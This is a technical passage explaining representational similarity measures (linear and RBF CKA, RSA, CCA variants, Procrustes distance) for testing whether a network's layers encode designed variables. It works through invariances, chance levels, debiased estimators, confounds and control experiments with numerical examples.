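Rotating the activations multiplies X by a matrix Q with QQᵀ equal to the identity matrix. Since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, the similarity matrix stays the same and so does CKA. Multiplying all activations by 3 multiplies every λᵢ by 9 in both the numerator and the denominator, so the factor cancels. Stretching a single direction can change CKA, because it changes that direction's variance relative to the rest. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that duplicating features reweights them just as scaling does. Four identical copies of a unit count as much as one unit with twice the amplitude, so a layer's CKA with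 Z depends on how many units encode each variable.

The formula becomes simpler in the worked case, where the designed variables are independent and standardised. All ten μⱼ are then almost equal and cancel out:

linear CKA ≈ Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ² / (√k × √Σᵢ λᵢ²)

Here rᵢ² is the share of the variance of component i that a linear regression on the designed variables explains. This regression predicts the network's main components from Z, but a recovery claim requires predicting Z from the network. A variable that the layer encodes faintly therefore has almost no influence on the score, even if a decoder could read it accurately.

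CKA reaches 1 only when XXᵀ is a multiple of ZZᵀ, so the centred activations must be a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of Z, possibly with some redundant units. If CKA is exactly 1, a linear decoder can therefore recover all ten variables with an R² of 1 on those inputs. A layer can also reach that R² with a CKA below 1, as the four-input layer shows. Even when CKA is 1, the variables may not be represented separately, because a rotation can mix them thoroughly.

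The theorem about layers as wide as the sample covers only indices that ignore every invertible linear mixing, so it doesn't apply to CKA, which is sensitive to stretching. Width still matters in practice, because the standard estimate of CKA rises towards 1 even for unrelated matrices as columns come to outnumber inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) remove this bias with a different estimator in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

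### RSA, step by step

RSA usually works with distances instead of similarities. A comparison with designed variables has four steps.

1. Choose a distance between two rows of X, such as the Euclidean distance.
2. Compute it for every pair of inputs and enter the results in a dissimilarity table. As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* explains, the basic version of this table is square and symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal. For 2,000 inputs it has 1,999,000 distinct entries.
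3. Build a second table from Z, using the distances between the designed variables' values. This table states the hypothesis that the network places two inputs far apart when their designed variables differ greatly.
4. List the entries above the diagonal in each table and correlate the two lists.

*Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* follows this pattern with a known variable, the position of a stimulus on a screen. The hypothesis table contains the Euclidean distance between each pair of screen positions. The neural table contains one minus the correlation between the neurons' responses to the two positions in each pair. A rank correlation measures how well the two tables agree.

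The choice of distance determines which changes to the activations affect the RSA score. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, so it doesn't change an RSA score based on them, just as it doesn't change CKA. Murphy and colleagues point out that RSA is sensitive to rotation when it uses correlation distance, the "one minus the correlation" of the macaque study. Correlating two rows involves subtracting from each row its average over all units, and rotating the activations changes that average. Klabunde and colleagues report that the original version of RSA used correlation distance.

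Correlation distance is also a poor choice for Z. It subtracts each row's average, which is meaningless if the row lists a position, a mass and a velocity. With only two variables, the correlation between two rows is always 1, −1 or undefined. The macaque study avoided this problem by using Euclidean distance for the stimuli.

The last step can use either Pearson correlation or Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank before correlating. Pearson correlation is 1 only if the two sets of distances have an exact linear relation, whereas Spearman correlation is 1 whenever both tables put the pairs in the same order. Spearman correlation can therefore still be 1 when a network compresses all large distances.

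That tolerance does not extend to distortions of the variable itself. For example, cup positions 0 and 1 are 1 apart, and positions 1.5 and 2 are 0.5 apart. If the network encodes the cube of the position, these distances become 1 and about 4.6, so the second pair is now farther apart than the first.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation barely matters in some data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how strongly many small brain areas agreed across people viewing the same scenes. The areas' scores under Pearson and Spearman RSA correlated at 0.99. RSA and CKA scores correlated less closely, at 0.91, and CKA gave higher scores to one high-level visual region and lower scores to early visual areas. The paper attributes this shift to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

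A researcher can also score each variable separately by building the hypothesis table from that variable alone, but a variable that the network encodes perfectly can still get a modest score if the network also encodes others. Suppose the network holds perfect copies of ten independent variables with the same distribution, and the tables contain squared Euclidean distances. The network's table is then the sum of ten one-variable tables that are almost uncorrelated, so its correlation with each of them is about 1/√10, or 0.32.

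### When RSA and linear CKA coincide

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) described linear CKA and RSA as closely related because both compare XXᵀ with its counterpart from the other system. Williams (2024) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* that the two methods return the same number if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both distance tables, and compares them by cosine instead of correlation.

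The squared distance between two inputs follows directly from the similarity matrix K = XXᵀ:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Centring a table here means subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adding back the mean of the whole table. Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i and Kⱼⱼ is constant down column j, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred similarity matrix. The factor −2 appears in both tables and cancels in the cosine, which leaves linear CKA. Alvarez (2026) writes out the cancellation term by term in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*.

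In the four-input example, the first row of the network's squared distances is (0, 4, 16, 20). Every row, every column and the whole table have a mean of 10, so centring subtracts 10 from each entry and gives (−10, −6, 6, 10). This is −2 times the first row of XXᵀ, (5, 3, −3, −5). Common versions of RSA skip the centring or use a different comparison, and their scores for the same two matrices vary widely.

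| Comparison of the four-input X and Z | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 |
| RSA, squared distances, centred, cosine | 0.86 |
| RSA, squared distances, uncentred, cosine | 0.94 |
| RSA, squared distances, Pearson | 0.69 |
| RSA, squared distances, Spearman | 0.87 |

The Pearson score differs from CKA here only because it leaves out the diagonal, which is a quarter of this four-by-four table. If the sample repeated the same four inputs hundreds of times, the two scores would almost agree. With other data, the scores can still differ even in a large sample, because Pearson correlation subtracts one overall mean rather than a mean for each row and column.

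Leaving out the centring has a more serious effect. Distances are never negative, so two uncentred distance tables always score as somewhat similar. In a short 2025 version of the paper, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, Williams arranges three inputs in a plane so that linear CKA is 0 while the uncentred cosine is about 1/3, the lowest it can be for three points in a plane. Williams leaves open whether centring is always desirable, and the equivalence does not cover rank correlations.

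Given this equivalence, a high centred RSA score adds no evidence of recovery beyond a high linear CKA score. Both measures give the same extra weight to directions of large variance.

### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to two inputs, and linear CKA uses the dot product. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) or Gaussian kernel, which computes similarity from distance:

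k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance grows. RBF CKA fills both similarity matrices with these values, centres their rows and columns, and applies the same formula as before. Williams shows that this too is a form of centred RSA, with 2 − 2k as the distance, where k is the similarity. This distance levels off at 2, so it is about the same for all pairs that are far apart.

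The bandwidth σ sets where the levelling off begins. Researchers usually express it as a multiple of the median distance between inputs, which makes the score independent of the overall scale. Two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.000004 if σ is 0.2 times that distance, 0.04 at 0.4 times, 0.46 at 0.8 times and 0.88 at 2 times. The score therefore depends only on which inputs are close neighbours when the bandwidth is small, and on the whole layout when it is large.

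The kernel doesn't serve its purpose when σ is very small or very large. As σ approaches zero, every input becomes similar only to itself. Both matrices then have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so any two representations score 1 on the standard estimate.

At the other extreme, Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. A large σ makes the kernel's exponent small, and for small u, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u. Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves the squared distances, which give linear CKA once centred. The difference between RBF and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², and its size depends on ρ, the ratio of the largest distance to the median distance. Alvarez advises setting σ below ρ times the median distance if the kernel is to have any nonlinear effect.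 For 2,000 inputs and ten normally distributed variables, ρ is a little over 2. Outliers raise ρ, and in very high-dimensional data it is close to 1.

Kornblith and colleagues reported in 2019 that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, but some results depended heavily on the RBF kernel's bandwidth, σ. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then used each index to find each layer's counterpart in another network. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time. RBF CKA did as well with σ at 0.8 times the median distance and reached 99.1% at 0.4 times, but only 80.6% at 0.2 times. With Transformers, the architecture behind language models, RBF CKA could do better than linear CKA. At one point in each block, RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 found 98.1% of the matches and linear CKA found 73.6%.

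CKA with an RBF kernel can detect relations that linear CKA misses. With enough data, the kernel's HSIC is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent, so CKA would be above zero for a unit that computes a². Nonlinear distortion can still change the index, however. Cubing a variable moves values near zero closer together and large values further apart, which changes the distances from which the kernel computes similarities.

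A paper that reports CKA should therefore specify which version it used. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) needed 12 names to distinguish the versions in the published code of five studies, and these versions gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets. They differ in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC, and whether the code returns CKA itself or the corresponding angle. On the angular scale, identical representations score 0 and the four-input example scores 0.54 radians, so a reader who mistakes one scale for the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

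### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is a more direct measure. It is the distance between two matrices after one has been rotated as close as possible to the other. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, revived this classical measure as an alternative to CKA and CCA, and later studies often include it for comparison.

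First centre the columns of X and Z, then divide each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that both have size 1. If Z has fewer columns, add columns of zeros until the widths match. The squared distance is

d² = min ‖XQ − Z‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀZ‖∗

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖XᵀZ‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀZ. The result is 0 when X is a rotated copy of Z and 2 when no unit has any covariance with any variable. Code may return either d or d². Klabunde and colleagues note that d satisfies the requirements of a true distance, which include the triangle inequality: a layer close to Z can't be far from another layer that is also close to Z.

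In the four-input example, XᵀZ has singular values 8 and 4 before normalisation. Procrustes distance uses their sum, 12, two thirds of which comes from the stronger direction. The numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, 64 + 16 = 80, and the stronger direction contributes four fifths of that. After normalisation, ‖XᵀZ‖∗ is 0.95 and d² is 0.10, so Procrustes distance also penalises unequal amplitudes, but less severely than CKA.

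Procrustes distance is defined by aligning columns, but it is closely related to measures that compare inputs. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) showed that a simple transformation turns it into Bures similarity, which is computed from the matrices XXᵀ and ZZᵀ alone. According to Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Procrustes distance also sets an upper bound on how far apart the best linear readouts from two representations can be. The readouts must therefore be similar when the distance is small, but they can also be similar when it is large.

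### Which changes affect which index

The next table shows how four changes to X affect each score while Z stays fixed. "Can change" means the score changes for at least some pairs of matrices. RBF CKA uses a bandwidth based on the median distance. Procrustes distance uses normalised matrices, and without that normalisation uniform scaling would change it.

Nonlinear distortion affects every index, but by different amounts. Suppose X starts as a perfect copy of two independent standard normal variables, a and b, and the unit that copies a then outputs a³ instead. Mean squared CCA falls from 1 to 0.8, because a linear readout of a from a³ has an R² of 0.6. Linear CKA falls from 1 to 0.47. Cubing also raises that unit's variance from 1 to 15, and rescaling the variance to 1 brings CKA back up to 0.8. More than half of the drop in CKA therefore came from the increase in variance, which doesn't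 affect how well a linear decoder can recover a.

| Index | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Stretching one axis | Nonlinear distortion of one variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean or mean squared | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | can change, if different components pass the threshold | can change |
| PWCCA, weights from X | can change | unchanged | can change | can change |
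| PWCCA, weights from Z | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change | can change |
| RBF CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change | can change |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | unchanged | unchanged | can change | can change |
| RSA, correlation distance | can change | unchanged | can change | can change |
| Procrustes distance | unchanged | unchanged | can change | can change |

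## Choosing inputs and establishing chance levels

A similarity score describes the relationship between X and Z only on the sampled inputs. The same network and index can give a very different score on other inputs, and with too few inputs the score can be far above zero even if the network encodes nothing relevant. So before interpreting any score, a researcher has to choose which inputs to show the network and work out what score to expect if X and Z are unrelated.

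### Variables that stand in for one another

In the worked case, the designer draws the ten variables independently. Suppose instead that they are the positions of ten objects on a moving tray, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.9 in the sample. A layer that encodes only one of the positions has a linear CKA of 0.91 with Z, compared with 0.32 if the variables were independent. Linear regression also gives a misleadingly high score, predicting the ten positions from this layer with an average R² of 0.83. For a pairwise correlation r, the average R² is (1 + 9r²)/10, and CKA is the square root of that.

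The mean squared CCA correlation, with k = 10, stays at 0.1 because CCA weights all ten directions of Z equally. But CCA can't reveal whether a unit tracks a variable in Z or one outside Z that correlates with it. If a lamp stands at the left edge of the table, the cup gets darker as it moves right. A unit that tracks the cup's brightness could then correlate with its position at −0.95, an R² of 0.90, which would raise every index as if the network encoded position.

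The obvious remedy for correlated variables is to draw every variable independently, including those left out of Z, such as lighting, texture and camera angle. If two variables are physically linked, no sampling scheme can separate them completely, and a high score can't show which one the network encodes.

### Confounds that produce near-perfect scores

In *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed how much a stand-in can raise a similarity score. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on the same photographs with a single coloured pixel added, whose location indicated the category. The second network learned to use only the pixel, so it classified the modified images perfectly and the ordinary ones at chance.

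The ten pixel locations were chosen so that the distances between them matched the distances between the ten categories in the first network's activations. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel locations were unrelated to the first network's distances, or when the test images had no pixel.

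In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near one another, faces nearer to faces than to bodies, and so on. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. This partly answers the objection that no real dataset contains such a carefully placed pixel, because many real features, such as colour and texture, plausibly follow the same hierarchy. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that the error is probable as well as possible, but they still had to plant the pixel, so how often natural confounds cause the error remains open.

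They also point out that some researchers would not call this an error, because on a holistic view of representation, two systems with the same pattern of distances represent the same thing by definition. Someone testing for recovery can't take that view, because the claim is about specific variables in the environment. For example, a network that encodes a pixel has not recovered the shape of a dog, however well the distances match.

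### Similarity that is already in the input

Inputs that look alike tend to produce similar activations in early layers, whatever the network has learned. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that two networks with random weights can therefore have a high CKA even though they compute quite different functions.

In a single wide layer with random weights, each unit computes a random weighted sum of the pixels. With many such units, the dot product of two inputs' activations is nearly proportional to the dot product of the inputs. The matrix of activation dot products, XXᵀ, is then nearly a multiple of the pixels' similarity matrix, so the layer's CKA with Z is close to the pixels' CKA with Z.

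Cui and colleagues propose a correction that uses regression to predict each network's similarity table from the similarity table of the raw inputs, then computes CKA on the residuals. After this correction, CKA between two random networks was 0.43, well below CKA between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

This correction can remove too much when a layer is compared with Z. Designed variables usually affect the pixels, so some of the similarity between raw inputs comes from similarity in Z. In the extreme case where the observations are a rotated copy of the ten variables, the subtraction leaves nothing of Z to compare. Reporting the raw input's score next to the layer's score is safer.

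### Categories, and results that change with the dataset

*Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) reports a version of the problem that occurs without a planted feature. When the inputs span many categories, CKA depends mostly on agreement about the categories and very little on agreement about individual images. The models with the least capacity agreed most closely. The paper suggests this is because small models lack the capacity to represent anything beyond the categories that every competent classifier must separate. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed that shared signal and revealed the disagreement between architectures.

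A designed environment has the same problem if it contains distinct types of scene. Suppose half the inputs come from a kitchen and half from a garage, and half of each designed variable's variance comes from the difference between the two rooms. A layer that encodes only the room then has a linear CKA of 0.88 with Z, even though it carries no information about any of the ten variables within either room.

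Rankings can also change with the inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, then tested whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. This depended mostly on how the models had been trained. Relative similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models and less consistent among supervised classifiers. Pairs with moderate average similarity varied the most across datasets. Using an RBF kernel or RSA gave similar results, so changing the index does not solve the problem.

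These comparisons are between networks, and the same models may not behave the same way when compared with a ground-truth matrix. But a researcher with a simulator can easily check this by computing the score separately for several kinds of input and reporting the range.

### Testing the inputs before testing the network

A simulation can show in advance whether a set of inputs can distinguish between competing explanations. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* for six neural networks that might explain how people judge face similarity. On randomly generated frontal faces, all six predicted people's judgments about equally well. The researchers then used an optimiser to find pairs of faces for which the networks' predictions differed.

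To choose among the optimised sets, the researchers ran what they call a model recovery simulation. They took a copy of one network trained from a different random start, added noise to its output, and treated the result as if it were the human data. They then checked whether the original network matched this data better than the other five networks did. The optimised faces passed this test more often than random faces in all three families of stimuli. The researchers kept 12 of every 36 candidate sets, largely based on this test.

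The same idea works for recovery, and it's easier there because the simulator's log supplies the ingredients:

1. List the rival accounts of what the layer might contain, such as "all ten variables" and "only the room".
2. For a candidate set of inputs, build an artificial activation matrix for each account from the log.
3. Add noise and unrelated content of realistic size, then score each matrix against Z with the planned index.
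4. Keep the inputs only if the account that deserves the highest score gets it.

In the kitchen and garage example, one artificial layer contains only the room. The other contains all ten variables exactly, plus the lighting, which has four times the variance of any single variable.

| How the inputs are drawn | CKA, only the room | CKA, all ten variables plus lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Variables differ between rooms | 0.88 | 0.82 |
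| Variables independent of the room | 0 | 0.62 |

The wrong layer scores highest on the first set of inputs, but the right layer scores highest by a wide margin on the second, even though its score is lower there than on the first. A researcher who picked inputs by looking for high scores would therefore choose the first set and identify the wrong layer.

### The chance level of CCA

Suppose X and Z are independent and Gaussian. A short geometric argument then gives the expected mean squared CCA correlation.

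Take one column of Z, centred and scaled to length one. Centred columns lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the p columns of X span a p-dimensional subspace of it. The R² from regressing the column on X is the squared length of its projection onto that subspace. A column of Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction. If we choose axes so that the first p lie inside the subspace, the column's n − 1 squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, 1/(n − 1). The p coordinates inside the subspace therefore contribute p/(n − 1) on average. The mean squared CCA correlation is an average of such projections over k perpendicular columns that span Z, so

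chance level of R²_CCA = p / (n − 1)

In the worked case, the chance level is 512/1,999, or 0.26. The number of designed variables doesn't affect it, because each direction of Z can be matched using all 512 directions of X. Reducing the chance level to 0.01 would take more than 51,000 inputs. The formula reaches 1 at p = n − 1, where the theorem about wide representations applies. For SVCCA, the number of directions kept from X replaces p, so truncating to 25 directions would give a chance level of about 0.01 with 2,000 inputs.

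### The chance level of linear CKA

CKA's comparison of similarity matrices can be written as a sum of squared dot products between the columns of X and the columns of Z. Let X and Z have independent standard normal entries, with each column then centred.

1. The numerator has pk pairs of one unit and one variable. The squared dot product of two independent columns is n − 1 on average, so the numerator is about pk(n − 1).
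2. The squared size of XXᵀ is the same kind of sum over pairs of X's own columns. Each of the p(p − 1) pairs of different columns contributes n − 1, and each column paired with itself contributes (n − 1)(n + 1). The total is p(n − 1)(n + p).
3. In the same way, the squared size of ZZᵀ is about k(n − 1)(n + k).
4. Dividing the numerator by the square root of the product of the two sizes gives

chance level of linear CKA ≈ √( pk / ((n + p)(n + k)) )

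The result is approximate because the last step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. Murphy and colleagues quote almost the same formula, with n + 1 in place of n, from a 2008 paper on the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA.

| Inputs n | Units p | Chance level, mean squared CCA | Chance level, linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 512 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 512 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
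| 1,000 | 512 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.30 |

All rows use k = 10. CKA has a much lower chance level than CCA here, partly because Z is narrow. The formula can't exceed √(k/(n + k)), which is 0.07 with 2,000 inputs, however wide the layer becomes. Comparisons between two wide networks have no such limit, and unrelated Gaussian data score 0.98 with 100 inputs and 4,096 units on both sides.

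Real activations are not independent Gaussian numbers, so the formula needs a check. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all possible shuffles of one matrix's rows, for any data:

average CKA after shuffling = √( PR(X) × PR(Z) ) / (n − 1)

PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions share the variance. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of the centred similarity matrix, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals d if d directions share the variance equally, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. For Gaussian data of the size in the worked case, PR is about 407 for X and 9.9 for Z, and the formula again gives 0.03. Trained layers often concentrate their variance in far fewer directions. If PR is 20 for X, the chance level falls to 0.007.

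The CCA result also follows from the same formula, without the Gaussian assumption. CCA treats all directions of a subspace equally, so the participation ratios become p and k, and the average over all shuffles is p/(n − 1). A concentrated spectrum therefore lowers the chance level of CKA but not that of CCA.

### Removing the bias from CKA

The standard estimate of CKA is biased upward mainly by the diagonals of the two similarity matrices. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ and ZZᵀ measure each input's similarity to itself, so they are positive even when the two representations are unrelated. In a layer of 4,096 independent standard normal units, an input's similarity to itself is about 4,096, while its similarity to a different input is typically about 64 above or below zero. With few inputs, the diagonal makes up much of the matrix.

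Debiased CKA leaves the diagonals out. Let K and L be the two similarity matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The estimator that replaces HSIC is

HSIC_u = [ ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣK)(ΣL) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

where ΣK and ΣL are the sums of all entries, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of row i. The first term compares the similarities of different inputs, and the other two do the centring without bringing the diagonal back in. Debiased CKA uses HSIC_u in both the numerator and the denominator. It can be slightly negative.

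In 2024, Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The biased score rose steadily with the number of columns, while the debiased score stayed at zero. The formula above gives a biased score of 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000.

They then compared image classifiers with brain recordings of people viewing the same images. Shuffling the images barely lowered biased CKA for functional MRI (fMRI) and didn't lower it at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG). Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data, but it showed no relation between the classifiers and the MEG data. The biased scores alone would have suggested alignment with both kinds of recording.

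Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles, whatever the layer's width, and that its typical deviation from zero is √(2/(n(n − 3))), where n is the number of inputs. This deviation is 0.014 with 100 inputs and 0.0007 with 2,000. A large n therefore makes a test against chance easy to pass. In the worked case, a debiased CKA of 0.05 would be very weak evidence of recovery, even though it is about 70 times the typical deviation.

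When RSA correlates only the distances above the diagonal, the average Pearson or Spearman correlation after a random shuffle is also zero, because every pair of inputs then has the same expected distance.

### Why two programs give different CKA scores

Much of the disagreement between published implementations also comes from the choice of estimator. Cloos and colleagues found three estimators of HSIC in the code they examined: the standard one, the unbiased one above, and a compromise that centres the full matrices and then drops their diagonals. The bias of the standard estimator shrinks as 1/n, and that of the compromise shrinks as 1/n².

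The three estimators give 0.86 (standard), 0.76 (compromise) and 0.69 (unbiased) on the cup and knife example from the discussion of CKA, which has four inputs and two units. All three are valid. Four inputs is an extreme case, but the estimators can also differ substantially with more. Cloos and colleagues ran their comparison on 40 inputs and 20 columns, where unrelated equal-variance data would score about 0.33 on the standard estimator and 0 on the unbiased one. They also found no simple way to convert one variant's scores into another's, because the gap depends on the data. With 2,000 inputs and ten variables the choice matters much less, though a paper should still name the estimator.

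### Four controls

Formulas for chance cover only the case where X and Z are unrelated. The controls below address that case first, then relations that are real but don't come from learning. Each control is worth running only if the score passes the previous one.

The first step is to recompute the score a few hundred times, each time with the rows of Z shuffled differently. Shuffling breaks the pairing between activations and variables but leaves both matrices otherwise intact. If the real score lies within the range of shuffled scores, sample size and width are enough to explain it. Gröger and colleagues use 200 shuffles and compute a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, adding 1, and dividing by 201.

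Shuffling single video frames in this control makes chance agreement look rarer than it is, because frames from one clip resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that respect the grouping, for example by exchanging whole clips. Someone who reports the best of 24 layers also has to pick the best of 24 in every shuffle for the comparison to be valid, applying the same shuffle to all layers.

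Even after the best-layer score is calibrated, biased CKA can distort comparisons between models, because the layer with the most spread-out variance sets the chance level for the whole model. Shi and colleagues found that this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family of language models. They argue that this effect could explain why convergence between large models seemed to disappear after calibration, and that the question is still open. Fixing the layer in advance and using a debiased estimator avoids most of this problem.

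The next comparison is with an untrained network that has the same architecture but random weights, preferably several such networks with different seeds. If they score as well as the trained network, the architecture and input are enough to explain the result, and training has contributed nothing that the index can detect.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *MiniWAM* how much this control can change a conclusion. They encoded clips of a robot at work with two pretrained vision systems, then passed each encoding through a small trained encoder. To test whether this second step made the two systems more alike, they computed debiased CKA on 1,800 clips from 90 tasks.

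| Main camera | Raw features | Untrained encoders | Trained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips together | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| After subtracting each task's average | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| After removing what task, progress and current frame predict | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The scores in the first row don't help judge the training, because they reflect differences between tasks, which any encoding of the clips preserves. This is true even though 0.89 is far above chance and the estimator has no width bias. In the second row, the trained encoders look better than the raw features, but untrained encoders account for about three quarters of the improvement. Only the third row shows a gain that comes mostly from training. It rests on one pair of trained encoders and one random initialisation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the exact sizes could change with another run.

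The raw input should also be scored against Z, with the pixels (or whatever the network receives) in place of X. A high score means that Z's structure was already available in the input. This comparison is still needed alongside the untrained network, because random nonlinear layers can make a variable easier or harder to detect, as the second row of the table suggests. Plain CCA doesn't work for this control in most visual environments, because even a 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 values, far more than the 2,000 inputs. Debiased CKA works, as does regression with a penalty on large weights, scored on held-out inputs.

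The raw input's score is a reference point, and a good network need not exceed it. If the pixels and the layer both score 0.6, the network may only have preserved information that was already in the pixels. The score is then evidence that the layer contains the variables, but not that the network learned to extract them.

Held-out inputs show whether the weights in CCA and regression fit noise. Suppose we find the canonical weights on 1,000 of the 2,000 inputs and apply them to the other 1,000. With unrelated data, the mean squared correlation is 0.51 on the first half and about 0.001 on the second. The split should keep related rows together, as Chen and colleagues did by assigning each robot demonstration entirely to one side. CKA and RSA fit no weights between X and Z, so this kind of split doesn't help them.

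Every index is more informative when it is also computed on held-out inputs that break the correlations between variables in the training data. If the cup was always darker when it was on the right, the new images can show it bright on the right and dark on the left. The score for position will then hold for a layer that tracks position but drop for one that tracks brightness. Dujmović and colleagues' pixel-reading network looked normal until they tested it on images without the pixel.

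## How high-variance directions decide the score

Linear CKA weights components by their variance, so one or two high-variance components can determine the score. The score can then stay near 1 when a variable is missing, or near 0 when every variable is present. A CKA score can therefore be a poor guide to how many variables a layer contains, even if it is higher than the scores for shuffled inputs, untrained networks and raw pixels.

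Four calculations give the size of both errors. They use independent variables z₁, z₂ and so on, each with variance 1, and a sample large enough to make chance agreement negligible. Each unit carries either one variable or something unrelated to all of them. If λᵥ is the variance that the layer gives to variable v, and μᵥ is the variance of that variable's column in Z, then

CKA = Σ λᵥμᵥ / (√Σλ² × √Σμ²)

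where Σλ² also includes the unrelated directions.

### High scores with a variable missing

Suppose the two columns of Z are 3z₁ and z₂, perhaps because the designer recorded the first variable in a smaller unit. If the network keeps z₁ and loses z₂, the layer's variances are 1 and 0, and those of Z are 9 and 1. CKA is then 9/√82, or 0.994, even though no decoder could recover z₂ from this layer.

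Standardising Z reduces the error but does not remove it. If a layer holds m of ten standardised variables with equal variance and nothing else, CKA is m/(√m × √10), or √(m/10). A layer that has lost one variable scores 0.95, and one that has lost five scores 0.71. Because of the square root, early losses lower the score less than later ones. The first lost variable lowers it by 0.05 and the ninth by 0.13.

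A high enough CKA rules out a missing variable. If Z has ten independent standardised columns and the layer's canonical correlations with Z are ρᵢ, CKA is at most √(Σρᵢ⁴/10), however variance is distributed across the layer's directions. If one variable is absent, at least one ρᵢ is 0, so CKA can't exceed √0.9, or 0.949. By the same inequality, a CKA of c guarantees an R² of at least √(10c² − 9) for every variable, measured on the rows used for the fit. That minimum is 0.16 at a CKA of 0.95, 0.78 at 0.98 and 0.89 at 0.99.

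*Contravariance Theory* proves a general version of this guarantee. As linear CKA approaches 1, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, must predict one representation well from the other. The score needed to rule out a missing variable depends on the variances in Z. If Z has columns 3z₁ and z₂, a representation that lacks one of these variables can still score as high as 0.994.

### Low scores with every variable present

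Now let Z be a single variable z, and let the layer have two units. The first equals z and the second equals 3u, where u is an unrelated variable, such as the brightness of the lighting. Both z and u have variance 1. A linear decoder recovers z from the first unit with an R² of 1. But the second unit has nine times the variance of the first, so the CKA between the layer and Z is 1/√(1 + 81), or about 0.11.

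CKA depends on how the unrelated variance is distributed across directions, as well as on its total. If nine separate units each carried unrelated content of variance 1, the total would again be 9, but CKA would be 1/√10, or 0.32. CKA is lower when the same variance is concentrated in one direction, because the formula squares each direction's variance before adding.

A layer can also score low without containing any unrelated content. Suppose a layer holds all ten standardised variables, each in its own unit, but one has ten times the amplitude of the others and therefore 100 times their variance. The numerator is 100 + 9 = 109, and CKA is 109/(√10 × √10,009), or 0.345. A layer with only the dominant variable scores 0.316, so the other nine together add about 0.03, even though all of them are perfectly decodable.

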